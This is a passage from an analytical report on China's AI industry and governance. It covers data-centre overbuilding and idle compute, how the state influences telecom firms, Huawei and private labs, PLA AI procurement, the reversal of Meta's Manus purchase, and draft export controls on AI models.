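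Copying can also show loyalty with little effort. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some provinces published plans quickly by copying the national text without working out how to apply it. But their evidence is thin. They cite Anhui as one of four examples of fast adoption, though by their own figures 17 of the 24 provinces with a plan were faster.

### Overbuilding and Xi's rebuke

By the end of 2024, local governments and companies had announced more than 500 data-centre projects and finished at least 150, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, which relays an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*. Chinese media reported that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle. Operators in Zhengzhou gave away compute vouchers to attract users, and some developers elsewhere sold off their chips.

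Xi criticised this pattern in July 2025, at a national conference on urban policy. He asked whether every province needed to develop AI, compute and electric vehicles. According to the account Bartley cites, he blamed poor coordination and oversight for duplication and waste, and attacked officials who launch ambitious projects to win promotion and then avoid responsibility when they fail. Xi evidently believed some version of the promotion hypothesis, whatever the academic evidence for it.

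The central government was already working on a remedy. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, drawing on Reuters, describes a plan to regulate data-centre growth and link the centres in one network through which operators could sell unused compute. The NDRC has since tightened control over where companies may build large new centres, and about 70 per cent of China's AI compute has joined the national network, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a commentary on Huxiu. Joining the network makes idle chips easier to find but does not by itself create demand for them.

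Beijing has had more success in steering where projects go than in limiting their number. The eight hub regions received more than 80 per cent of the compute added in 2025, according to a National Data Administration report summarised in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (Zhao, 2026). But building continued after Xi's speech. A year later, in July 2026, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties were winning projects from major cities. The authorities in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, had just announced a 100 billion yuan compute park, and Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan centre.

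Some of this construction may have had Beijing's approval. For instance, work began that same month on a 5.1 billion yuan centre in Qingyang, which lies in one of the official hubs. But ministries had promised "balanced and orderly development" of data centres as early as 2021, and Xi was complaining about its absence four years later. A single decision-maker in full control would not have needed to repeat itself so often.

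### Idle chips and a national shortage

China was still adding AI compute centres in 2026, even though much of the capacity on offer in 2025 had gone unused. By June 2026 it had more than 500 centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Total capacity was between 2,185 and 2,450 exaflops, depending on the source, up from about 1,590 at the end of 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, calculated that AI data centres had offered 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 (a card-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) and that customers had used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent.

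Meanwhile, Alibaba's chief executive told investors that the company had almost no idle chips. One leading AI company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had nearly run out of compute, according to *Economic Daily*'s *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026). Such behaviour is better evidence of a shortage than the available estimates of its size. Guo puts the shortfall at about 17 per cent by comparing supply in June with a demand of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026. But *China Science Daily* (2026) reports the same number as a forecast of China's total AI compute in 2026, which measures supply.

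The idle share is uncertain too, partly because people measure different things. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five measures in common use, from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of compute that earns money. It also objects that the 80 per cent figure mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres. Zhang Jin, of Tencent Cloud, puts the average use of AI chips below 30 per cent and derives the number by multiplication:

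useful output = rated capacity × efficiency × load

He estimates that the average chip is busy half the time (a load of 0.5) and runs at 60 per cent of its rated speed when busy (an efficiency of 0.6). Multiplying the two gives 30 per cent. Because this measure also counts speed, a chip that worked around the clock at that efficiency would reach only 60 per cent, and a figure of 30 per cent does not mean that 70 per cent of the chips sit unused. The card-hour figure is closer to what most people mean by idle capacity.

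Usage also varies widely between centres, which averages don't show. Guo reports that the best medium-sized centres, with around a thousand chips, run at 60 to 85 per cent of capacity, while most that are state-owned or in the west run at 25 to 45 per cent. The three state telecommunications companies make money overall. Small centres, traditional data-centre firms and compute companies owned by local governments account for most of the idle capacity.

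The shortage and the surplus can exist together because a customer who needs compute often cannot use the compute that is free:

- **Wrong chips.** Centres with chips from Nvidia or Huawei are full, while most of those that bought lesser-known brands are idle. Developers would have to adapt their software to the unfamiliar chips, which is slow and risky. A centre that bought chips for training large models may also suit inference, the running of finished models, rather badly.
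- **Wrong place.** The west has about 33 per cent of China's AI compute but, by market estimates, only 11 per cent of the demand. The east has 56 per cent of the compute and 74 per cent of the demand. Some regions are so far from Shanghai that data takes up to 100 milliseconds to travel between them. That hardly matters for training a model, but is far too slow for a self-driving car.
- **Poor networking.** Different owners run centres with different chips, and linking them wastes much of their power. There is also no trusted way to measure and bill for work that crosses from one owner's machines to another's. This is one reason why a country's scattered chips cannot simply be added up.
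- **Weak management.** *Economic Daily* describes a centre whose staff did not know its software well. Use stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came to help, and then rose above 80 per cent.

Timing adds to the mismatch. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, complained at a conference in November that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle the rest of the time, and that prices do not vary enough to even out demand (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

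In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 data centres in China building by building. They found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, more than in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of it. They rightly call it lazy to assume that China's data centres are mostly empty shells, but they agree that vacancy is high even as capacity for AI is short. This is partly because the industry grew up serving many small customers, while AI companies want very large sites. Local officials are therefore responsible for only some of the mismatch. Demand also shifted quickly, and American export controls limited the supply of the most sought-after chips.

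### Duplication as the price of experiment

Defenders of the system can reply that waste is how China finds out what works. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described how Chinese local officials try out their own policy models and top leaders decide which ones to spread. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* (2025) applies this idea to AI regulation and compares China with the United States. American states lead in regulating AI, while the federal government does relatively little. China is more centralised, but its local governments still carry out AI policy and do much of the experimenting with it.

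Wu sees both China and the United States moving towards fragmented regulation because technology companies increasingly act as regulators alongside the government and exploit differences between jurisdictions to get rules that suit them. If so, local variation in China is partly a product of business influence, and not every difference between cities is an experiment that Beijing wanted. But an American state can legislate on its own authority, while in Heilmann's account Chinese leaders keep the final say over which local models survive.

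The main argument for tolerating duplicate data centres is future demand. China's AI models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than 140 trillion by March 2026. At that rate, a centre that looks excessive one year could be full the next. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, notes that infrastructure left over from past technology booms sometimes found new uses, and suggests that idle centres could serve cloud computing, manufacturing or video games. One local success is Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has cheap electricity and is conveniently located for Beijing. It had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centres online in 2025, and 12.5 gigawatts in operation or planned by June 2026.

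But chips lose their value much faster than railways or dams. According to the Huxiu commentary on the NDRC's tighter controls, a new generation now arrives every twelve months, and AI equipment may soon lose its value within two years. Many centres would then be obsolete before they had earned back their cost. Demand may well grow enough to use the buildings and their power supply, but it is much less likely to grow in time to use the chips now idle in them.

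Experiments are also useful only if they differ from one another and if somebody ends the failures. Guangxi's turn towards South-East Asia meets the first condition. A county that fills a hall with little-known chips because its neighbours did so learns almost nothing that its neighbours don't already know. The second condition is harder to meet, because the city investment companies that pay for many of these centres can often keep borrowing after a private owner would have had to close. *Economic Daily* recommends that local governments sign up users before building, and subsidise the users instead of the builders. Customers would then decide which centres survived, and officials would lose some of their freedom to build centres just to have something to report.

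## State-owned firms, Huawei and the private AI companies

Local governments can build data centres, but companies supply the chips, run the machines and train the models. The state-owned telecommunications operators, Huawei and the private developers of AI models do most of this work in China. They want different things from Beijing, and a rule that brings Huawei more orders can raise costs for a company such as Alibaba. The party-state can put pressure on all of them, but most of its tools for doing so are better suited to stopping a company than to deciding what it should invent.

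### What each kind of company needs

The Party chooses the senior executives of the three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, so these executives have reason to show progress on national goals as well as profits. The operators also want to grow beyond phone and internet services. China Mobile plans more than 500 billion yuan of procurement in 2027, including over 100 billion for AI computing (Li, 2026, *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*). Its chairman expects its AI computing capacity to double in each of the next two years. All three operators now sell AI tokens for 9.9 yuan a month (廖, 2026, *MWC Shanghai 2026 Reveals China's AI Infrastructure Lead*).

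The operators are also important customers for Chinese hardware. In June 2026 China Telecom named the winners of an order for 40,000 servers, with a budget of up to 11.55 billion yuan. *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (Liu, 2026) reports that 28,000 of these are of a type tied to Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Huawei did not bid, but all six winners of that part of the order had public links to Kunpeng. Kunpeng processors are general-purpose, so the order is weak evidence of demand for domestic AI chips. A China Telecom tender in November was more relevant, because it covered about 5,248 servers for training and running AI models. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, argues that such orders give domestic chipmakers money for research and a reason to improve.

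In June 2026 the NDRC was drafting a plan that would help both the operators and Huawei. PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*, relaying a Bloomberg story, describes a national network of AI data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years. State operators could run most of the centres. Tomás (2026), in *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*, reports that at least 80 per cent of the technology would come from domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

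Huawei is not state-owned, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, its success in 5G and that of its rival ZTE helped persuade Chinese leaders that state-led development could work for AI too. Huawei makes Ascend AI chips and Kunpeng processors. Chinese AI chips still cannot match the quality of American designs, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the German think tank MERICS. Many customers would presumably choose Nvidia's chips if they could buy them freely. Huawei therefore gains when Washington's export controls or Beijing's own rules keep foreign chips out of China.

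The private developers include large internet companies (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent) and start-ups (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot). They want the best chips available, whoever makes them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese labs had adapted to the shortage of advanced chips but still wanted more of them. Engineers have to spend time making models work on domestic hardware. A government order to buy Chinese chips would bring Huawei revenue but give these developers more work.

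Private developers also want foreign customers and capital. The start-ups Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax have listed their shares in Hong Kong, where foreign investors can easily buy them. Z.ai had a market value of US$95 billion in June 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Such companies have good reason to appear independent of the state, since foreign governments are more likely to restrict a company that the Chinese state appears to run.

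### Shares, vetoes and Party cells

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, examined how the state deals with private AI companies as an investor, a regulator and a customer. Their main sample is fifteen companies that MOST named as "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019, each with a field to lead. They used company filings, procurement contracts and a few interviews, and reached three findings:

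- As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake or none, and influences strategy without running the company.
- As a regulator, it relies heavily on local governments, which offer companies money and leniency to win their cooperation.
- As a customer, it restricts what companies may do with government data.

Minority state shareholdings averaged 6.17 per cent across the fifteen companies in December 2024. Ten had no state equity, while Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, had 41.6 per cent. Without Hikvision, the average falls to about 3.6 per cent. The paper has some careless errors, such as counting three companies with state equity in its text but five in its table, though either count supports the first finding. A more serious problem is that the list of companies is old and omits ByteDance, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

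A minority stake lets the state make its views heard inside a company. A subsidiary of state-owned China Mobile owns part of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and nominates a director who sits on the board's strategy committee. But the subsidiary agreed not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders, and a single director cannot force a plan through the board.

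DeepSeek shows how little a later investor may be able to demand. It took no outside venture capital until 2026. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan, of which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, provided 20 billion. Some observers had expected the state's main semiconductor fund to lead the round, but it did not. State-backed institutions did join the next round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent of that round, which would give it roughly 1.3 per cent of the company. A stake of that size would not by itself let China Mobile overrule Liang, though the investors have not published their terms.

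**Special shares**, or golden shares, give the state more power for less money than ordinary shares. A state-affiliated body buys about 1 per cent of a company and receives rights that can include a board seat and a veto over investments or senior appointments. A fund that CAC controls has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Cheng and Lim's table lists Alibaba and Tencent with no state equity because its ownership figures mostly cover parent companies. Officials can use a veto to block a deal or an executive's appointment, but not to write a research plan or make engineers carry it out.

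**Party cells** are branches of the Communist Party inside companies. The Party's constitution calls for one wherever there are at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to provide for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the cell has the weaker role of promoting Party policy and seeing that the company obeys the law. It can pass on instructions and report what it sees, but it has no formal power to choose the company's products.

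Personal ties may matter more than party cells. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. Cheng and Lim treat these seats as a channel for state influence, but they also describe executives using them to lobby. Robin Li of Baidu pressed for rules that would help his company put self-driving cars on the market.

### Subsidies and government contracts

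**Subsidies** influence where companies work and what they report. Shenzhen has offered up to 500 million yuan a year for researching and training AI models. Other cities pay companies for registering a model. Shanghai's Xuhui district, for example, raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. That gives a small start-up a reason to move, but it is only one ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in June 2026, so it would hardly persuade DeepSeek to change its research.

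Cities also compete by regulating companies lightly. Wuhan licensed Baidu's fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had a national law on liability for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Meituan began commercial trials of delivery drones in Shenzhen in 2021 but received approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Both companies could offer investment and prestige to a city in return for leniency, which gave them bargaining power.

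Cheng and Lim take such cases as evidence that regulation in China is collaborative and doesn't have to work by command. This is persuasive for taxis and drones, which cities want to attract, but less so for chatbots, because the CAC sets the rules on political content nationally and city governments cannot waive them.

Procurement lets the state choose which companies it buys from and on what terms. This gives it the most influence over companies that depend on government customers, such as those selling facial recognition to the police, and little over companies that earn their income from consumers or overseas developers. State-owned buyers can also create a market for products that private customers might reject, as the telecommunications operators do by buying domestic servers.

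Government contracts might also give companies valuable data. Earlier research by Martin Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms innovated more after winning public-security contracts, and attributed much of the effect to surveillance data. Cheng and Lim dispute that explanation. They found a contract under which Yitu, a facial-recognition company, had to give the railway police in Nanjing all custom-made software, including its source code. Yitu also had to return the police's data and delete its own copies. Huawei accepted similar limits when it provided cloud services to the Sichuan government, and faced a penalty of 30 per cent of the contract's value if it broke them. Cheng and Lim argue that companies innovate after winning contracts because they are paid to build new products for demanding customers.

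Cheng and Lim's evidence weakens a common version of the unitary model, in which the state automatically hands its surveillance data to Chinese companies to help them win the AI race. But two contracts cannot settle the matter, because they show only what the companies were allowed to do. Huawei's was also for cloud services, so training data may never have been at issue. Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal sharing.

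### Permission to launch and to sell shares

Registration gives CAC control over the Chinese market. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public applies to its local CAC branch, which forwards the application to the national office for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a *WIRED* article. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Local regulators had registered another 435 apps that run on models already filed.

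The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market until its answers are politically acceptable, but it has much less power over research. The registry does not cover internal company tools, military projects, services offered only abroad or models that a company never releases. It also lists models by family, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry even though R1 was a major advance.

The registry is one of the best sources on who builds AI in China. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, analysed more than 6,000 of its records up to November 2025 for *China's AI Landscape*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk. *China's AI Landscape* builds partly on an earlier dataset from the consultancy Trivium China. There are fewer models than records. Judging by the official totals, most records must be filings for individual algorithms, such as one that generates speech or video, and a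 company may file many of these.

Private companies have led the development and deployment of models since 2023, although Qian's text does not give their exact share. State-owned firms are active but secondary. China Mobile had registered three models, China Telecom five, and Inspur, a state-backed computer company, seven. Many of the state entries are for narrow uses, such as the five medical assistants that public hospitals had registered and the seven customer-service assistants that state-controlled banks had registered.

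Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80 per cent of all development and deployment. These areas have the most money and talent, but they also offer some of the most generous rewards for registering a model, so the count partly reflects which cities pay for filings. Qian concludes that China's AI industry is more a competition among companies and cities than a central plan. Her data support this as a description of who builds public products. They cannot show how far the companies obey the Party, because a private company that followed every hint from Beijing would still be registered as private.

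**Control of stock listings** affects a company's access to capital. A company needs approval from the exchange and the national securities regulator to sell shares in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Since 2023, Chinese companies listing abroad or in Hong Kong have also had to file with that regulator. The regulator can delay or prevent a share sale, which may ruin a start-up that is running out of money. It cannot make a company list, and it has less influence over one that can raise money elsewhere. DeepSeek had grown entirely on money from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, until its first outside funding round, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

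### Stopping a company and directing its research

A supporter of the unitary model could argue that these ownership figures are irrelevant, because the Party can control a company without owning it. No Chinese court is likely to protect a founder from the top leadership, so on this view Alibaba would be just as obedient with no state shareholders as with a state majority.

This is largely right about the state's power to stop a company, which three firms could do little to resist in 2020 and 2021. In November 2020 the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale up to then. In July 2021 CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it listed in New York, and Didi left the New York exchange the following year. Also in July 2021, the government banned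 for-profit tutoring of children in core school subjects. The ban wiped out much of the business of TAL, which MOST had named an AI National Champion two years before.

There is less evidence that the state can direct private companies' research. The National Champions programme seems mostly to have endorsed what the companies were doing. The government asked iFlytek to lead in speech, Baidu in self-driving cars, Hikvision in video and JD.com in supply chains, and each was already working in that field. Two less obvious choices had little visible effect on later priorities. Tencent was to lead in medical imaging and Alibaba in city management, but Tencent's registered generative AI products focus on entertainment and Alibaba's favour online shopping. This comparison is only suggestive, since the registry would miss an imaging system built for hospitals.

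The programme's planners also failed to anticipate large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to Carnegie, when the government wrote the 2017 plan, leaders thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance and speech recognition, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. They could not have ordered companies to pursue a breakthrough they did not expect. DeepSeek, which became China's best-known AI developer, was not a National Champion, and its founder set its research goals and funded the work.

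Beijing may still have more influence over companies than the evidence shows. Cheng and Lim argue that companies adjust to political expectations without being told to, and a private conversation between an official and a founder leaves no public record. When a company does what Beijing wants, an outsider often cannot tell whether it obeyed or had the same interests. The most useful cases are therefore those where the two want different things, such as purchases of Nvidia chips.

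The state seems able to direct some kinds of work. It can order state-owned telecom operators to buy domestic equipment and pay a company to build a product to its specifications. Chinese engineers also spend time adapting models to domestic chips, though American export controls would have forced them to do some of this anyway. But the state has the most control over companies such as China Mobile, which do relatively little of the research on the most advanced models.

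Divided authority helps explain why stopping a company is easier than directing one. CAC can block a chatbot and the securities regulator can hold up a share sale without a city government's help. To direct a laboratory's research for years, officials would have to agree on its goals, its funding, the chips it may use and the content rules its models must meet. Different bodies control these things, so a city can pay a developer to build a model that CAC then keeps off the market. The top leaders could impose an agreement, but they would first need to know which research to order.

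## Security organs and the control of technology leaving China

In 2026 Chinese officials undid the sale of Manus, an AI start-up that had already moved to Singapore and joined Meta. This went further than their actions against Ant and Didi, which still had their businesses in China when officials stopped them. The public decisions on Manus came from two economic bodies, the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs export controls and trade policy. The order to undo the sale was based on national security, but the security agencies had almost no visible part in the case.

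### Four bodies with a security mandate

The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, the Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the military. The Central National Security Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi, is supposed to coordinate their security work.

Of the civilian security bodies, the police are the most visibly involved in AI. Their minister co-signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, and police forces buy facial recognition. In AI, the intelligence ministry is known mainly for warning on its social media account that careless use of AI tools can leak secrets. The National Security Commission met under Xi in May 2023 and called for better governance of data and AI security, but it publishes only brief accounts of a few of its meetings. None of this shows how much influence these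 bodies have when ministries disagree about AI. Lieberthal's interviews were mostly with economic officials, so they help little with this question.

### What the army buys, and from whom

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is easier to study because it publishes some of its contracts. In a CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 PLA award notices from 2023 and 2024 for AI-related contracts. They found the notices using keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the model's work by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models.

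1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "non-traditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Non-traditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | about 410 (inferred from the averages) | 423 | 764 |
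| Total value, where published | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average value, where published | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |

The share of non-traditional vendors therefore depends on the measure. They make up 72 per cent of these organisations and won a little under half of the contracts, but received only 26 per cent of the money. The PLA's old suppliers still won the most contracts individually, with 92 going to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates and 90 to the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. The most successful non-traditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

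The category of non-traditional vendors is also looser than it sounds, because it relies on what companies report about themselves. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners afterward. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as non-traditional although the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in it. It sold the TB-001 armed drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the military with a complete weapons system.

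All three groups won slightly over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and McFaul and colleagues see signs of real competition in this. The evidence is weak because the success rates were bound to be high. The notices name only the three most competitive bidders, and the sample leaves out organisations with fewer than two wins.

The notices show that the PLA gets civilian technology by paying for it. Companies bid because military contracts can bring higher margins, subsidies and access to tenders that the PLA does not publish. This differs from the usual American account of "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, in which any Chinese AI company can be put to work for the PLA. It is unclear whether the policy caused the growth in new suppliers, many of which appeared during a general boom in Chinese technology.

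Buying also lets the army get what it needs from institutions outside its command, so it has less reason to bargain with the ministries that oversee them. Seven universities with close ties to the defence industry won 114 of the contracts, and they answer to MIIT, not to the PLA. Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading civilian universities, won 7 and 15.

But the notices that include a value add up to only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The notices leave out classified purchases, which may well include the most important work. They also cannot show how the PLA decides what it wants. A later CSET study of the army's requests to suppliers found that they include drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that make decisions autonomously, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army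 wants to weaponize AI*.

### The sale of Manus

Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as browsing the web and writing reports. According to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, people soon began to argue over whether it was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of other companies' models. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company in April. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off many of its staff in China and stopped offering Manus there.

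On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company published the price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts it at about $2 billion. Regulators first stepped in formally on 8 January 2026, when MOFCOM's spokesperson, He Yadong, said the ministry and other departments would assess whether the purchase complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment.

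In late March several foreign news organisations reported that China had barred some Manus executives from leaving the country. These exit bans are the only sign that a security organ was involved in the case, because the border officers who enforce them work for an agency under the Ministry of Public Security. But other bodies can request exit bans, and the reports do not show who requested these.

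On 27 April the NDRC announced in a single sentence on its website that the office in charge of the security review of foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and required the parties to undo it.

### How the security review works

This review is often compared to CFIUS, the American committee that examines foreign investments for risks to national security. The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead it, other agencies take part when a deal touches their field, and the office that issues the decisions sits in the NDRC. Geopolitechs describes two conditions that can trigger a review:

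- **A sensitive sector.** This used to mean mainly defence, energy and critical infrastructure, but officials now include data, AI and digital platforms.
- **Foreign control.** An investor does not need a majority of the shares. A contract or a board seat can be enough if it gives the investor real influence over decisions.

Under the formal procedure, companies file their deal, officials make an initial assessment, and difficult cases go on to a deeper or "special" review. Officials can approve the deal, approve it with conditions (such as keeping data in China) or prohibit it. They can also investigate a deal that nobody filed, even after it has closed. In practice, companies often sound out the regulators before filing, then redesign or abandon a deal that looks likely to fail, so public prohibitions are rare. China's system has fewer detailed rules and published precedents than the American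 one, so officials have more discretion and investors find it harder to predict the outcome.

Many lawyers and policy specialists had expected the government to use export controls against Manus. Officials may have avoided them because proving a breach would have meant identifying a controlled technology that Manus had taken to Singapore, and outsiders could not even agree on how much technology of its own the company had. A security review does not require that proof, but it does require officials to treat the purchase of a Singapore-based company as a foreign investment in China, so they must have given Manus's Chinese origins more weight than its location.

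State television's explanation supports this. It described the banned practice as going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning washing off a company's Chinese identity before selling it, according to *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026).

The government also said that it still welcomed foreign investment in technology, according to South China Morning Post coverage in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). That promise was easy to make, and a list of protected technologies would have been more useful to investors trying to work out which start-ups foreigners could still buy. The April notice did not include one.

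### How the sale was undone

Meta complied, and from the start of June it blocked Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In July, news emerged of a plan for three of Manus's earlier Chinese backers, Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund, to buy the company back for $2 billion. Tencent would hold the largest stake but not a majority, and Manus would stay in Singapore, according to 钛媒体's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东*.

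On 11 August Manus announced that it was separating from Meta. It said it would delete some users' data from the period since the sale to comply with rules in unnamed "specific jurisdictions", according to the statement quoted in AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirms that by early September it was operating independently under its original founders. The share sale is less certain. In mid-August the press still described it as a deal Tencent was going to make, and Tencent had not commented.

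Meta stood to recover roughly what it had paid for Manus but to lose the growth since then. 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) relays an estimate that Manus's annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million by June, partly thanks to Meta's advertising systems. The new shareholders may have paid less than their stakes were worth.

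A source quoted by 杨 said that regulators led the share transfer and private investors supplied the money that let Meta leave. If that is accurate, officials helped choose the next owners as well as vetoing the sale. That would be closer to directing a company than anything they did to Ant or Didi. But they did not make Manus move back to China, and there is no sign that they told it what to build.

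### Limits on access to the best models

By the time Meta began to cut Manus off, officials were considering limits on the models themselves. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters in July, in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, that MOFCOM had led a series of meetings over the previous month with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. NDRC officials also attended. The participants discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones.

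The account rests on three unnamed people, and some of its details come from only one of them. One said officials had discussed making it an offence under the national security law to steal or leak AI technology, and had raised the possibility of new limits on who may fund AI start-ups. Two said the scope was still under discussion and that any restrictions might apply only to future models.

Fear of American models was part of the background. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and about what Washington might do with it. In June the American government had itself barred foreign nationals from accessing Mythos and Fable, a related general-use model, though it later lifted the ban for Fable.

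The proposed limits conflicted with official support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Such models have helped Chinese companies win users abroad because foreign developers can adapt them cheaply. Those developers can also run the models on their own chips, which suits a Chinese industry short of compute. But a company cannot recall a model after people download it. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a compromise, which Potkin found in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and companies could not publish the most sensitive models or could offer them only in China.

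On 16 October MOFCOM and MOST published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list and need a licence to export those on the restricted list. Xinhua, which interviewed MOFCOM's spokesperson, gives the example of AI that generates and mutates malicious code for the prohibited list, and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities for the restricted list. The prohibitions would also cover core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

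For most uses of a restricted model abroad, the draft is fairly permissive. The spokesperson explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an API (a link between the customer's software and the developer's servers) | Outside the controls |
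| As a small version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Export controls apply, but an automatic licence may be available |
| As an open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On other servers abroad | Export controls apply |

Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The spokesperson said companies with automatic licences could export almost as soon as they filed. These licences presumably would not help companies export anything on the prohibited list.

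With immediate effect, and until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register with the government before they export any of the listed technologies. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) applies this rule to sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad, and transfers of ownership or control of technology in China to a foreign entity. A start-up that tried to repeat Manus's route with a listed technology would therefore have to tell the government in advance.

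On 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's models were already available abroad, so the announcement mattered mainly as a sign that open releases could continue. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December.

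The draft is narrower than what Potkin described in July. Ordinary foreign users can keep using even a restricted model online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding. The draft also did not settle whether China will limit foreign funding of AI start-ups. Officials may have dropped the harsher ideas after hearing from the companies, or those ideas may never have been more than suggestions.

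### Agencies in concert or security case by case

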